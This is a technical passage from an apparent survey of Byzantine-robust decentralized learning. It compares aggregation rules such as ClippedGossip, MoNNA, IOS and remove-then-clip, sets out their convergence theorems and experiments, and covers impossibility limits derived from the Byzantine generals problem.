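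To stop the drift in the Byzantine case, the threshold has to shrink as the honest devices come to agree. A fixed threshold may still work in training, because the gradient steps pull the models back towards a low loss each round.

### How much to clip

The right threshold balances two errors. Compare a round of ClippedGossip with an ideal round, in which device i averages only honest models and gives the Byzantine neighbours' weight to its own. Byzantine messages push the device at most δτᵢ away from the ideal result, which favours a small threshold. Clipping an honest difference of length a > τᵢ loses a − τᵢ, which is less than a²/τᵢ. If Sᵢ is the weighted sum of the squared distances to the honest neighbours, clipping therefore loses at most Sᵢ/τᵢ in total, which favours a large one. The two bounds are equal at

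τᵢ = √(Sᵢ/δ),

and together they then come to 2√(δSᵢ). On average over the honest devices, Sᵢ is at most 4ρ², where ρ² is their mean squared distance from their own mean. The error is therefore at most 4√δ · ρ in root mean square. The ideal round multiplies the distance from the mean by at most 1 − γ, where γ is the spectral gap of the honest subgraph.

He and colleagues' one-step theorem has this form. With an appropriate threshold, a round of ClippedGossip brings the mean squared distance from the old honest mean down to at most

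(1 − γ + c√δ)² ρ²,

and moves the mean itself by at most c√δ · ρ, where c is a constant. Without Byzantine devices this is the standard result for plain gossip. If the honest devices already agree, ρ is zero and they stay where they are, whatever their Byzantine neighbours send.

The theorem guarantees progress only if c√δ is smaller than γ, so the Byzantine weight δ must be below γ²/c². The distances and the drift then both shrink by a constant factor per round, and the drift summed over all rounds is at most c√δ · ρ/(γ − c√δ), with ρ measured at the start. If c√δ exceeds γ, the bound allows the devices to move further apart. He and colleagues prove that on poorly connected networks no algorithm can avoid this kind of limit.

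The theorem gives no value for c, which determines how strict the condition is. The simple calculation above yields c = 4, and a more careful version yields 2. He and colleagues conclude that ClippedGossip is provably robust with, for example, a spectral gap of 0.35 and 10 per cent attackers, but this requires c to be at most about 1.1. On the ring of ten, γ² is about 0.017, while a single Byzantine neighbour can have a weight of a quarter at a device that also has two honest neighbours. The theorem therefore does not cover even one attacker there unless c is very small.

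### The guarantee for training

For training, each device takes its momentum step and then combines models by ClippedGossip. He and colleagues assume that the honest subgraph is connected, that the noise in the gradients has variance at most σ², and that the gradients of the losses change smoothly. The losses need not be convex, so the theorem applies to neural networks in principle. If δ is at most of order γ², the squared length of the gradient of the honest devices' average loss, averaged over the rounds, falls to the order of

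δζ²/γ² + ε,

where ζ² is the heterogeneity and ε can be as small as one likes, given enough rounds. A gradient of zero means that the model is at a stationary point, where small steps no longer improve it. The honest devices also reach agreement, with a mean squared distance from their mean of order ζ²/(γ²T) after T rounds.

Longer training does not shrink the term δζ²/γ². It is zero if all honest devices have the same data distribution or if there are no Byzantine neighbours. Otherwise, a bottleneck in the network increases it by reducing the spectral gap γ, and halving γ quadruples the term.

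Attackers also reduce how much adding devices speeds up training. The main term in the number of rounds needed is proportional to σ²(1/n + δ)/ε², where n is the number of devices. Without attackers, doubling the number of devices halves this term, but with δ = 0.1, going from ten devices to a thousand only cuts it by about half.

This theorem places a weaker requirement on the network's layout than the trimming theorems do, replacing (2F + 1)-robustness with a connected honest subgraph and a Byzantine weight that is small relative to γ². He and colleagues give an example with ten honest devices in two clusters joined by a single link, and two attackers that have no links to the devices at the bottleneck. The network is not robust enough for the trimming theorems, but honest information can still cross the link untouched. In their test with different data in each cluster, ClippedGossip was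 the only robust rule that brought the two clusters to agreement.

He and colleagues tested the role of δ/γ² in an averaging task with four honest devices, two holding 0 and two holding 200. Two Byzantine devices attacked the honest devices in the middle of the network. Across many combinations of link weights, the final error of ClippedGossip grew almost linearly with δ/γ², and neither δ nor γ alone explained it. The coordinate-wise median and the ordinary trimmed mean could not bring the honest devices any closer together.

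### The dumbbell experiment

The digit test on which three existing rules failed used a network that He and colleagues call a dumbbell. It consists of two cliques, groups in which every device is linked to every other, joined by a single link that acts as a bottleneck. One clique had the digits 0 to 4 and the other had 5 to 9. ClippedGossip did about as well on this test as plain averaging.

The three other rules all lose the one model that crosses the link, but for different reasons:

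- The trimmed mean removes its parameters as extreme values.
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the models. The models from the device's own clique lie close together and hold it there, and the pull of a lone distant model does not grow with its distance.
- MOZI, later renamed UBAR, keeps the nearest models and then tests them on a sample of the device's own data. It drops any that do worse than the device's own model, and a model trained on the digits 5 to 9 does badly on the digits 0 to 4.

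ClippedGossip shortens the difference but keeps its direction, so the device still moves a little towards the model from the other clique in every round. The digit experiments used a fixed threshold of 1 by default.

He and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first, bucketing, comes from earlier work on training with a server. It averages the received models in random groups, here pairs, before applying the rule, which makes an unusual model less extreme. Under attack, however, a Byzantine model also spoils any honest model it is paired with. The second remedy added one random link between the cliques, which raised the spectral gap from 0.0154 to 0.0286.

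| Rule | Original dumbbell | Bucketing | Extra link | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | about 50% | about 1 point better | about 50% | above 50% |
| Trimmed mean | about 50% | above 50%, behind ClippedGossip | about 50% | above 50% |
| MOZI | about 50% | almost unchanged | about 50% | above 50% |
| ClippedGossip | close to plain averaging | slightly better | faster | above 50% |

By itself, the extra link helped only plain averaging and ClippedGossip, because the other rules rejected the new messages for the same reason as the old ones. In theory, reducing the distance tenfold takes about 79 gossip rounds with the link instead of about 148, and the factor 1/γ² in the training theorem becomes less than a third as large. He et al. recommend adding random links, but this helps only if the rule uses the extra information.

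Two cliques can each learn an accurate model without agreeing on the same one. He and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, this time giving both cliques the same mix of data. With the geometric median and the trimmed mean, the average model of each clique was more than 80 per cent accurate, but the average model over all twenty devices was below 30 per cent because the cliques had settled on different solutions. With ClippedGossip, the overall average model was at least as accurate as either clique's.

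These results measure how much a defence degrades learning when nobody attacks. Plain averaging causes no such degradation, and a rule could also do well on this test by clipping very little.

### Tests with attackers

He and colleagues tested resistance on two further networks, each with two Byzantine devices and different data on the honest ones. For the first, a small-world network, they arranged ten honest devices in a ring and moved each link at random with a probability of 15 per cent. The second was a torus, a grid whose opposite edges join up, with nine honest devices. They report spectral gaps of 0.084 for the small-world network and 0.131 for the torus.

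The attacks came from work on training with a server. In "a little is enough", attackers send the honest mean shifted by a small multiple of the standard deviation, so the message looks plausible. In inner product manipulation, they send the honest mean, reversed and scaled. The other two attacks were label flipping, in which attackers train on false labels, and bit flipping, in which they reverse the sign of their updates. ClippedGossip performed best throughout, but the geometric median came second and also did very well here, so the clear advantage of ClippedGossip is on networks with severe bottlenecks.

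The theory does not explain this success. On the small-world network, γ² is about 0.007, while a Byzantine neighbour typically has a weight of around a quarter, about 35 times as much. ClippedGossip worked far outside the range the calculation above allows, so the bound may be loose or these attacks may have been weak. He and colleagues also report only one run per setting, so small differences between rules mean little.

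In another test, one of five honest devices on a ring had three Byzantine neighbours and only two honest ones. The trimmed mean and the geometric median sometimes withstood attack when every device had a majority of honest neighbours, but always failed when this device did not. ClippedGossip, with a threshold of 0.1, still withstood it. However, all five devices had the same kind of data, so a device that was hardly influenced by its neighbours could also have learned well.

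ClippedGossip has a limit in practice. On a version of the dumbbell with eleven honest devices, He and colleagues tested it against dissensus, an attack designed to keep neighbouring devices' models apart. As they raised δ from zero to one half with the spectral gap held constant, accuracy fell markedly. At high δ, the average of all honest models performed worse than the average within each clique.

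### A threshold that no device can compute

The main objection, raised in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024), a preprint by Gaucher, Hendrikx and Dieuleveut, is that the threshold in the theorems requires an average over a device's honest neighbours, and the device does not know which neighbours are honest. If it did, it could ignore the others and would not need to clip. A threshold that relies on such unavailable information is called an oracle threshold. The averaging test that closely matched the theory also used this threshold.

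He and colleagues propose an adaptive threshold that uses only what a device can see. The device sorts its neighbours by distance and takes the nearest ones until their weights reach 1 − δ. It then sets τᵢ to the square root of the weighted sum of their squared distances. The device has to count its own model, at distance zero, towards the 1 − δ total so that it can leave out Byzantine neighbours of total weight δ. In the five-device example, the device holding 1 starts with a threshold of about 1.7, compared with 3.7 from the formula √(Sᵢ/δ). The thresholds shrink as the honest devices' models approach each other, and all four models settle at about 3, even though the Byzantine device sends 100 in every round.

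Byzantine neighbours cannot inflate this threshold. The device and its honest neighbours together have a weight of at least 1 − δ, so the sum over the nearest models of that weight cannot exceed the sum over the honest ones. Lie He and colleagues say the adaptive threshold is generally a bit smaller than the theoretical one, which limits the attackers but slightly slows convergence.

They tested adaptive and fixed thresholds on a smaller dumbbell with five honest devices and one Byzantine device in each clique, under bit-flipping, label-flipping and "a little is enough" attacks. The adaptive threshold did well in all cases. Fixed thresholds from 0.1 to 10 gave similar results, so the exact value mattered little there. He and colleagues therefore recommend the adaptive threshold in general, but they prove nothing about its convergence.

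The difference between the adaptive and oracle thresholds can determine whether honest devices reach agreement. In the earlier example, one group of ten devices holds 0, another group of ten holds 1, and each device has one partner in the other group. All the devices are honest, but each allows for one Byzantine neighbour. Under the adaptive rule, a device leaves out its partner and finds the rest of its group at distance zero, so the threshold is zero and no value ever changes, as under W-MSR. The oracle threshold counts the partner as honest, so it is 1 and the groups average normally. In training, noisy gradients keep the models within a group slightly apart, so the adaptive threshold is not exactly zero. But when a group agrees closely, the adaptive rule still lets in very little influence from outside, even if all of it is honest.

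### Clipping seen from the links

*Byzantine-Robust Gossip* derives clipping from the dual approach, a standard optimisation technique. Averaging is treated as a constrained problem in which each device's model should stay close to its starting value, but the models at the two ends of every link must be equal. The dual approach gives each link a multiplier λᵢⱼ, a vector that sets the penalty for disagreement between those two models. For given multipliers, each device's best model is its starting value plus or minus the multipliers on its links. The dual problem is to find the best multipliers instead of the best models.

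For the link between i and j, the gradient of the dual problem is xᵢ − xⱼ. A gradient step changes the multiplier by −η(xᵢ − xⱼ). This step is the plain gossip update when written in terms of the models. The multiplier is thus a running total of everything that has crossed the link.

In the dual view, a Byzantine device corrupts only the gradient entries for its own links. Clipping those entries limits the damage, and for averaging with one common threshold, clipped gradient descent on the dual problem is exactly ClippedGossip. The running total on each link has length at most η times the sum of the thresholds used so far, so a Byzantine device can add no more than that through each link.

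### One threshold for all, or one for each device

If both ends of a link use the same threshold, one device gains what the other loses, so clipping honest messages leaves the honest mean unchanged. This is why the fixed threshold in the five-device example led to exactly 22 when all devices were honest. With separate thresholds, one end may accept a difference in full while the other clips it. In the same all-honest case, the adaptive rule, set to tolerate one Byzantine neighbour, moves the device at 100 down to about 40 in the first round while the others barely rise, so the mean falls from 22 to about 10.

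*Byzantine-Robust Gossip* gives a rule for setting a common clipping threshold low enough that the benefit of averaging outweighs the possible bias. If no positive threshold meets this condition, the devices stop. Under this rule, the squared distance of the honest models from their original mean never increases, and it falls whenever two linked devices with different models exchange them unclipped.

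That guarantee requires the devices to coordinate on a single number despite the attackers, which is easier than agreeing on a whole model but still hard. It also requires the Byzantine links to be few. If all honest devices are linked to each other and each has k Byzantine neighbours, having more than 4k³ honest devices is enough for large models. That is more than 108 honest devices when k is 3, and more than 4,000 when k is 10.

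A common threshold can't ensure agreement either. Suppose one honest device holds 1, all the others hold 0, and the Byzantine devices, none of them linked to the device at 1, also send 0. To be safe, the rule must clip at least as many links as the Byzantine devices control, since any link left unclipped could carry an arbitrarily large value. If they control more links than the device at 1 has, the clipped links include every link between different values, so the threshold drops to zero and the device at 1 never moves.

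Separate thresholds can ensure agreement, and the preprint's version is easy to compute. A device with k Byzantine neighbours lowers its threshold until it clips 2k of the differences it receives. At most k of those come from Byzantine neighbours, so at least k are honest differences no shorter than the threshold. The total Byzantine pull therefore cannot exceed the total length of these honest differences, which shrinks as the devices approach agreement. A device that does not know k can use an upper bound on it, although a high bound slows averaging when there are no attackers.

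In the five-device example, the device with value 1 receives differences of 1, 2, 3 and 99 and sets its threshold to 3. With the theorem's step size of one quarter, all four honest devices agree on about 3.19 after two rounds and stay there. Their average squared distance from the true mean falls from 1.25 to 0.47.

The proof covers unit weights and requires

4bμₘₐₓ ≤ μ₂²,

where μₘₐₓ is the largest eigenvalue of the honest subgraph's Laplacian. On a complete graph, both eigenvalues equal the number of honest devices, so there may be one Byzantine device for every four honest ones. That is a breakdown point of one fifth, and the five-device example lies exactly on it. On sparse networks the condition is far harsher. For an honest ring of ten, it allows b to be at most 0.009, so it excludes even a single Byzantine neighbour. A torus of nine honest devices allows 0.375, which again excludes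 one.

The figure of one fifth applies only to agreement. The bound on the final bias grows without limit as the Byzantine share approaches one fifth. The bound guarantees a result closer to the honest mean than the starting values were only if 16bμₘₐₓ is less than μ₂², which on a complete graph means a Byzantine share below one seventeenth. With 100 honest devices, the theorem guarantees agreement with up to 25 Byzantine ones, but it guarantees a smaller error than at the start only with six or fewer.

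These guarantees all apply only to averaging. For squared distances the dual gradients are easy to compute, but with a general loss each device would have to solve its own minimisation problem in every round, which takes a lot of computation for a neural network. In the final version of their paper, Gaucher, Hendrikx and Dieuleveut (2026) still claim convergence guarantees only for averaging, and discuss the potential of the dual approach for other losses. The theorem by He and colleagues does cover training, but only with the oracle threshold. A later rule, CS+ by Gaucher and colleagues, combines a threshold that devices can compute with a proof for training.

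## Nearest-neighbour averaging and other rules that discard models

Clipping leaves every neighbour some influence, including the Byzantine ones. Another family of rules discards the most suspicious models and averages the rest. Trimming discards values for each parameter separately, whereas these rules compare whole models by distance. The simplest is nearest-neighbour averaging, in which a device averages only the models closest to its own. *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) combined it with local momentum in an algorithm called MoNNA.

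### One round of MoNNA

MoNNA needs a fully connected network of n devices, at most f of them Byzantine. In each round, an honest device takes its usual momentum step and then does the following:

1. It sends the moved model to every other device.
2. It waits for n − f − 1 models to arrive. It cannot wait for more, because the f Byzantine devices may never send anything.
3. It discards the f received models that are farthest from its own.
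4. It averages the remaining n − 2f models, including its own.

Messages may take any length of time to arrive. The devices use signed echo broadcast, a protocol in which recipients countersign a message before anyone accepts it, so a Byzantine device cannot send different models to different devices.

In the five-device example, each honest device receives 100 and two honest values, while the third honest value is late. The device discards 100 and averages the two honest values with its own. If the late value is always the honest one farthest from the device's own, the devices at 1, 2, 3 and 4 move to 2, 2, 3 and 3. The gap between the two pairs then shrinks to a third of its size in every round, and all four devices converge to the true mean of 2.5.

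### Why the limit is one fifth

Let D be the largest distance between any two honest models. Two honest devices each keep n − 2f of the n models, so each keeps at most 2f that the other does not. Any model that both keep cancels out when we subtract one average from the other. The rest form at most 2f pairs, with one model from each device, and at most f of these pairs contain a Byzantine model.

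The models in an honest pair are at most D apart. A Byzantine model can survive only if the device discarded an honest one at least as far away. It is therefore within D of the device that kept it, and within 2D of every honest model. Together the pairs contribute at most fD + 2fD = 3fD, so the two averages differ by at most

3fD / (n − 2f).

This is less than D exactly when n > 5f. The count of f pairs depends on the broadcast protocol, because without it one Byzantine device could insert a different model into each selection.

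Repeated exchanges therefore bring the honest devices' models together whenever fewer than a fifth of all devices are Byzantine. To tolerate that fraction during training, Farhadkhani and colleagues need a number of exchanges per gradient step that grows with the logarithm of n. Their main theorem uses one exchange per step and requires n ≥ 11f, so at most one eleventh of the devices can be Byzantine.

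### The (α, λ)-reduction

To prove that training converges, Farhadkhani and colleagues need only two facts about the way devices combine their models. Let V be the honest models' mean squared distance from their own mean before they communicate. An (α, λ)-reduction guarantees, for any starting models and any Byzantine messages, that

- the mean squared distance afterwards is at most αV;
- the honest mean moves by a squared distance of at most λV.

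Plain averaging on a complete network achieves α = λ = 0 without Byzantine devices, but has no finite λ when a device is Byzantine. Ignoring all neighbours gives λ = 0 but α = 1. When n ≥ 11f, one exchange of nearest-neighbour averaging gives α = 9.88f/(n − f), which is at most 0.988, and λ = 9f/(n − f).

During training, each gradient step with learning rate s adds squared disagreement of order s²(σ² + ζ²) between the models, where σ² is the variance of the batch noise and ζ² is the heterogeneity. The exchange then multiplies the total squared disagreement by α. If α is below 1, the two effects balance, and the squared disagreement stays at order s²(σ² + ζ²)/(1 − α)².

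The honest mean takes an ordinary gradient step, and then the exchange displaces it by a squared distance of at most λ times this disagreement. Dividing the displacement by s turns it into an error in the gradient, with a squared size of order λ(σ² + ζ²)/(1 − α)². The devices also compute their gradients at slightly different models, but that error disappears as s shrinks. The mean therefore behaves like a single model trained with a gradient that is wrong by a limited amount. Training keeps reducing the loss until the true gradient is about as small as the error. After T rounds, its expected squared length is of order

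√(σ²/(nT)) + λ(σ² + ζ²)/(1 − α)².

The first term is the usual one for training without attackers, and the second does not shrink with longer training. This argument works for any rule that satisfies the two conditions with α below 1 and a finite λ, even if the rule's output jumps when a neighbour crosses the cut-off.

### How momentum helps

To keep a false model from being discarded, an attacker must make it about as close to the receiving node's model as the honest models are, so the spread of the honest models limits how far the attacker can shift the average. Momentum reduces the part of this spread that comes from batch noise, which lowers that limit.

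MoNNA's experiments use β = 0.99, which reduces the noise variance to 1/199 of its value in a single gradient, and the standard deviation to about a fourteenth. If all devices have similar data, the shift in the "a little is enough" attack also shrinks to about a fourteenth.

Momentum can also introduce error, because it contains gradients from earlier models that may no longer point the right way. To limit this error, the proof sets 1 − β² = 12Ls, where s is the learning rate and L bounds how quickly the gradients can change. With a smaller learning rate, earlier gradients stay relevant for longer, so β can be closer to 1. Disagreement between models could also grow, because distant models produce different gradients, which enter the momentum and push the models further apart. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that a small enough learning rate prevents this.

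With momentum, the lasting error from σ² disappears and only the part from ζ² remains. For n ≥ 11f, the bound becomes

√(σ²(1 + f)/(nT)) + (f/n)ζ²,

up to constant factors, and it applies to each honest device's own model. No algorithm can improve on the order of the second term.

### Cost and constants

With f Byzantine devices, each honest device computes about 1 + f times as many gradients as it would without attackers to reach the same noise error. For 10 Byzantine devices among 110, the factor is 11. When the fraction of Byzantine devices is close to one fifth, the factor becomes (1 + f)², or 441 for 20 Byzantine devices among 101. An earlier algorithm, LEARN, needs a number of gradients proportional to 1/ε⁵ to reach an error of ε, so halving the error takes 32 times as many gradients, compared with four times as many for MoNNA.

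Each device sends its model to all n − 1 others in every exchange, so communication grows with the size of the network. In a network of a thousand devices, each device sends 999 copies, not counting any extra messages for the broadcast protocol.

The theorem's constants are very large near its limit of one eleventh, where its bound on the lasting error is about 33 million times ζ². With one Byzantine device among 101, the bound is still about 130 times ζ². The proof shows that the error is bounded at one eleventh, but the bound is too loose to indicate much about how good the model will be.

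### Tests on images

In their main experiment, Farhadkhani and colleagues trained a neural network on CIFAR-10 with 16 devices, three of them Byzantine. The data differed moderately between devices (a Dirichlet parameter of 5). They repeated each run five times and made every honest device receive the Byzantine messages first. The attacks were "a little is enough", inner product manipulation, label flipping and sign flipping.

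MoNNA was almost as accurate under all four attacks as plain training was without attackers. ClippedGossip did about as well under label flipping, but its accuracy fell to 10 per cent, no better than guessing, under inner product manipulation and sign flipping. BRIDGE and LEARN ended near 10 per cent under every attack. LEARN also computed 2,001,000 gradients per device, against 100,000 for the others. A test on MNIST with 26 devices, five of them Byzantine, led to the same conclusions.

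The theory does not cover these results. Three out of 16 is more than one eleventh, and the devices made only one exchange per step, whereas the proof for shares close to one fifth requires more than twenty. The comparison does not isolate the effect of nearest-neighbour averaging, because the methods also differed in momentum. MoNNA used β = 0.99, ClippedGossip used β = 0.9, which leaves about ten times as much noise variance, and LEARN and BRIDGE used no momentum.

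Farhadkhani and colleagues left sparse networks to future work. Gaucher and colleagues later extended nearest-neighbour averaging to these networks with a rule called the geometric trimmed sum.

### Iterative outlier scissors

Wu, Chen and Ling (2022), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules*, designed a rule for sparse networks called iterative outlier scissors (IOS). It measures distance from the neighbourhood's average instead of from the device's own model. Each device estimates how many of its neighbours are Byzantine, q, and then proceeds as follows:

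1. It computes the weighted average of all the models it still trusts, including its own.
2. It discards the model farthest from that average, but never its own.
3. It repeats both steps until it has discarded q models.
4. It adopts the weighted average of the rest.

Recomputing the average after each removal matters because one extreme model can pull the average so far that another Byzantine model is closer to it than an honest one. Suppose a device holds 3, its honest neighbours hold 1, 2, 4 and 5, and two Byzantine neighbours send 20 and 1,000. With equal weights, the average is about 148. Removing the two farthest values at once would discard 1,000 and the honest 1, but keep 20. IOS first removes only 1,000, which brings the average down to 5.8. It then removes 20, which is now the farthest value, and the device ends with 3, the honest mean.

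IOS takes its weights from the Metropolis-Hastings rule, so a hub does not gain extra influence. Wu and colleagues tested this on a network whose nodes had different numbers of neighbours. Under sign flipping, IOS reached 90.21 per cent accuracy on MNIST, while a version with equal weights reached 89.26 per cent.

The basic theorem assumes that q is at least the true number of Byzantine neighbours, and that the q largest neighbour weights have a sum w of less than one third. The distance between the result and a weighted average of honest models is then at most 12w/(1 − 3w) times the largest distance between that average and any honest model in it.

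For the devices to reach agreement during training, w has to be much smaller. On a complete network with N honest devices, it must be below 1/(96√N + 3), so the proof covers a single Byzantine device only when there are more than 9,000 honest ones. The condition 8b√h ≤ μ₂, which Gaucher and colleagues attribute to the same analysis, is looser because it leaves out the factor of 12 specific to IOS. The analysis depends mainly on two numbers, the limit on the error and the unevenness of the weights. Both also matter when devices add noise to their models for privacy, according to *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning* (2023).

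In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on MNIST in a network of two groups, with ten honest devices and two Byzantine ones. Each device had images of only one digit. The average accuracy of the honest devices, in per cent, was as follows.

| Attack | Plain averaging | Trimmed mean | ClippedGossip | IOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.73 | 91.72 | 91.73 | 91.73 |
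| Random noise | 15.79 | 90.08 | 91.55 | 91.68 |
| Sign flipping | 48.99 | 72.02 | 48.99 | 91.66 |
| Isolation | 10.00 | 58.53 | 86.12 | 91.64 |
| Copying an honest model | 91.66 | 87.21 | 91.65 | 88.84 |
| A little is enough | 91.11 | 77.85 | 91.11 | 82.78 |

In the isolation attack, Byzantine neighbours choose their messages so that a plain average returns each device's own model. Each device then learns only from its own data and can recognise only one of the ten digits. IOS was clearly the best rule under sign flipping and isolation. ClippedGossip used a fixed threshold of 0.3, and its accuracy matched plain averaging exactly under two of the attacks, so it probably clipped very little in those cases. The table therefore gives little evidence about how ClippedGossip performs with a well-chosen threshold.

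Wu and colleagues also varied the number of attackers in random networks with 20 honest devices, where each pair of devices was linked with probability 0.7. IOS worked well with up to six Byzantine devices and deteriorated from seven onwards. Six attackers make up 23 per cent of the 26 devices, far more than the agreement theorem covers.

### Remove-then-clip

In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Remove-then-Clip Aggregation*, Yang and Ghaderi (2024) object that IOS is slow when many neighbours may be Byzantine, because a device must recompute the average and the distances after each removal. Their rule measures all distances once, from the device's own model. It needs an upper bound, δmax, on the Byzantine weight around any honest device.

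1. The device removes its most distant neighbours one by one, as long as their total weight does not exceed δmax.
2. It gives their weight to its own model.
3. It clips the differences to the remaining neighbours at τ, and adds them up with the usual weights.

The threshold is τ = √(S/δmax), where S is the weighted sum of the squared distances to the neighbours that remain after the removal. This is the oracle threshold of ClippedGossip with the remaining neighbours in place of the honest ones, so a device can compute it from the distances it observes.

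In the five-device example with δmax = 0.2, each honest device removes the value 100 and clips nothing. After one round the four honest values are 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8, and their mean is still 2.5. In general, if all weights are equal and a device removes m neighbours with a total weight of exactly δmax, it clips at most m − 1 of the others. The rule therefore relies mainly on removal, and clips only the few remaining neighbours whose values stand out.

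As in the theorem for ClippedGossip, the honest subgraph must be connected, δmax must be at most of order γ², and the lasting error is of order δmaxζ²/γ². However, the bound for a single round is weaker because it depends on the largest squared distance to an honest neighbour instead of the weighted sum of these squared distances. If a device has 20 honest neighbours with weights of 1/21 and only one of them differs from it, the bound is about fifty times as large as the one for the oracle threshold.

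When δmax is unknown, Yang and Ghaderi suggest starting with a small value and raising it until training converges with acceptable accuracy. This could fail against an attacker who behaves well until the devices have settled on a value.

They tested the rule on MNIST in random networks of 30 devices, where each pair was linked with probability 0.5. They sorted the images by digit before dividing them among the devices. For a neural network, remove-then-clip had the highest accuracy under all three attacks. The table shows its lead in percentage points.

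| Attack | Byzantine devices | Lead over ClippedGossip | Lead over geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product manipulation | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| A little is enough | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Dissensus | 5 | 13 | 14 |
| Inner product manipulation | 10 | 26 | 22 |
| A little is enough | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Dissensus | 10 | 35 | 26 |

The results show an advantage over clipping alone. Yang and Ghaderi did not include IOS or nearest-neighbour averaging in these tests, so the results do not show whether adding clipping to removal helps.

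### Just inside the cut-off

All these rules discard a fixed number or weight of models, regardless of who sent them. If an attacker's model is slightly closer to the device's own than the farthest honest model is, the device keeps the attacker's model and discards the honest one. The average then includes the attacker's model and loses an honest model that would have helped counteract it.

Under nearest-neighbour averaging, this can be enough to defeat the rule when exactly a fifth of the devices are Byzantine. Suppose two honest devices hold 0, two hold 1, and a fifth device sends −0.99. Each honest device has received only one of the two messages from the opposite pair. Since −0.99 is slightly closer to 0 than 1 is, the devices at 0 discard the 1 and move to −0.33. The devices at 1 discard the −0.99 and move to 0.67. Both pairs have moved down by about a third, and the gap between them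 has hardly changed. If the attacker repeats this every round, each time sending a value below the lower pair by 99 per cent of the current gap, the honest devices eventually agree on −99. With a percentage closer to 100, the attacker can move them arbitrarily far.

With a smaller Byzantine share, the gap shrinks quickly enough to limit the total drift, but attackers can still do damage. In the IOS experiment, the "a little is enough" attack reduced accuracy to 82.78 per cent, while plain averaging reached 91.11 per cent under the same attack. Most of the loss therefore came from the defence, which discarded honest models trained on digits the device had never seen. When Wu and colleagues gave all devices the same mix of digits, IOS reached 91.61 per cent under this attack. Remove-then-clip also had its smallest lead against this attack in the neural-network tests.

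A bottleneck makes the problem worse, even without an attacker. In the earlier network, where one group holds 0 and the other holds 1, IOS and remove-then-clip stall, like W-MSR, if each device allows for one Byzantine neighbour.

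## Limits that no rule can pass

W-MSR, IOS, remove-then-clip and the adaptive version of ClippedGossip work differently, but all four stall on the same network of two groups of ten. No rule that offers the same protection could do better on that network. The oldest proof of a limit on every possible rule concerns the Byzantine generals problem.

### The one-third limit

Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), consider a commander who sends his lieutenants an order to attack or to retreat. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he sent. With a commander, two lieutenants and one traitor among the three, no method can ensure this:

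- Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but the second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first that his own order was to retreat. The first lieutenant must attack, because the commander is loyal.
- Suppose instead that the commander is the traitor, and orders the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat. The first lieutenant again has an order to attack and a colleague who reports an order to retreat, so he attacks. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant retreats, and two loyal lieutenants have done different things.

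The result extends to larger armies. If some method let 3m generals cope with m traitors, three generals could use it by each playing the parts of m of them. A single traitor among the three would control only m parts, so the method would let three generals cope with one traitor, which is impossible. Coping with m traitors therefore requires at least 3m + 1 generals. Lamport and colleagues also show that this number is enough. With four generals and one traitor, each lieutenant passes his order on to the other two and follows the majority of the three reports he then has. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants have the same three reports and so make the same choice. If a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant still has two true reports out of three.

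Gossip learning requires less than this, since the honest models only need to end up close together. Lamport and colleagues show that this weaker aim is just as hard. Suppose three generals, one of them a traitor, could ensure that loyal lieutenants attack within ten minutes of each other, and within ten minutes of the time a loyal commander orders. The commander could then use 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who settles on 1:10 or earlier attacks, and one who settles on 1:50 or later retreats. One who settles on a time in between copies the other's decision, or retreats if the other is also undecided. Two loyal lieutenants' times are never more than ten minutes apart, so they cannot make opposite decisions. The generals would then have solved the original problem, which is impossible for three generals with one traitor.

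Fischer, Lynch and Merritt (1986) show in *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* that tolerating f Byzantine devices in approximate agreement and several related tasks requires more than 3f devices and a connectivity of at least 2f + 1, meaning that removing 2f or fewer devices cannot split the network. Their proofs assume deterministic algorithms and no digital signatures.

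### Why a server raises the limit to one half

A trusted server removes the Byzantine generals' problem of reaching agreement. Each device sends one gradient to the server, which combines all the gradients once and returns the same model to everyone. A Byzantine device can send a false gradient, but it cannot send different ones to different devices. The honest devices therefore always have the same model, and the only remaining risk is that false gradients make that model a bad one.

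If fewer than half of the devices are Byzantine, the median of all the reported numbers stays within the range of the honest devices' numbers. If half are Byzantine, no rule can guarantee this. For example, when five devices report 0 and five report 1, either group could be the honest one, and the server has no basis for choosing between them.

Devices without a server can get into the same position if they can sign their messages, because a traitor then cannot misreport what someone else said. Lamport et al. show that with unforgeable signatures, honest participants can agree however many traitors there are. Honest devices could then obtain identical lists of everyone's values and apply the same rule to them, as a server would. He et al. object that this takes communication that grows with the square of the number of devices. Every device would also need an identifier that all the others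 know, which they consider unattainable on a general network.

### Three cliques

Gaucher and colleagues extend the one-third limit to sparse networks. Their proof uses three cliques of m devices each. Every device is linked to all the others in its own clique and to k devices in each of the other two, and every link has weight 1. One whole clique is Byzantine, but the honest devices do not know which. Each honest device has m − 1 + k honest neighbours and k Byzantine ones, so b = k.

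The proof first shows that a clique in full agreement cannot change its value. Suppose all devices in clique 1 hold 0, clique 2 also reports 0, and clique 3 reports 1. If clique 3 is Byzantine, the honest devices agree on their true mean and their error is zero. An error-reducing algorithm must multiply the squared error by a factor below one, so the error has to stay at zero and no device in clique 1 may change its value. If clique 2 is Byzantine instead, clique 1 receives exactly the same messages and also stays at 0, even though the honest mean is then 0.5.

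Now suppose cliques 1 and 2 are honest and hold 0 and 1 respectively, while clique 3 is Byzantine. The devices in clique 3 report 0 to clique 1 and 1 to clique 2. Each honest clique then receives its own value from one of the other cliques and the opposite value from the other, so it cannot move. The mean squared error therefore stays at 0.25, and the algorithm is not error-reducing after all.

A similar limit holds if the algorithm is allowed a small error instead of none. Suppose it may leave a mean squared error of up to ε when the honest devices start in agreement. The devices in clique 1 can then move by at most √(2ε) in root mean square, however far apart the two honest cliques start.

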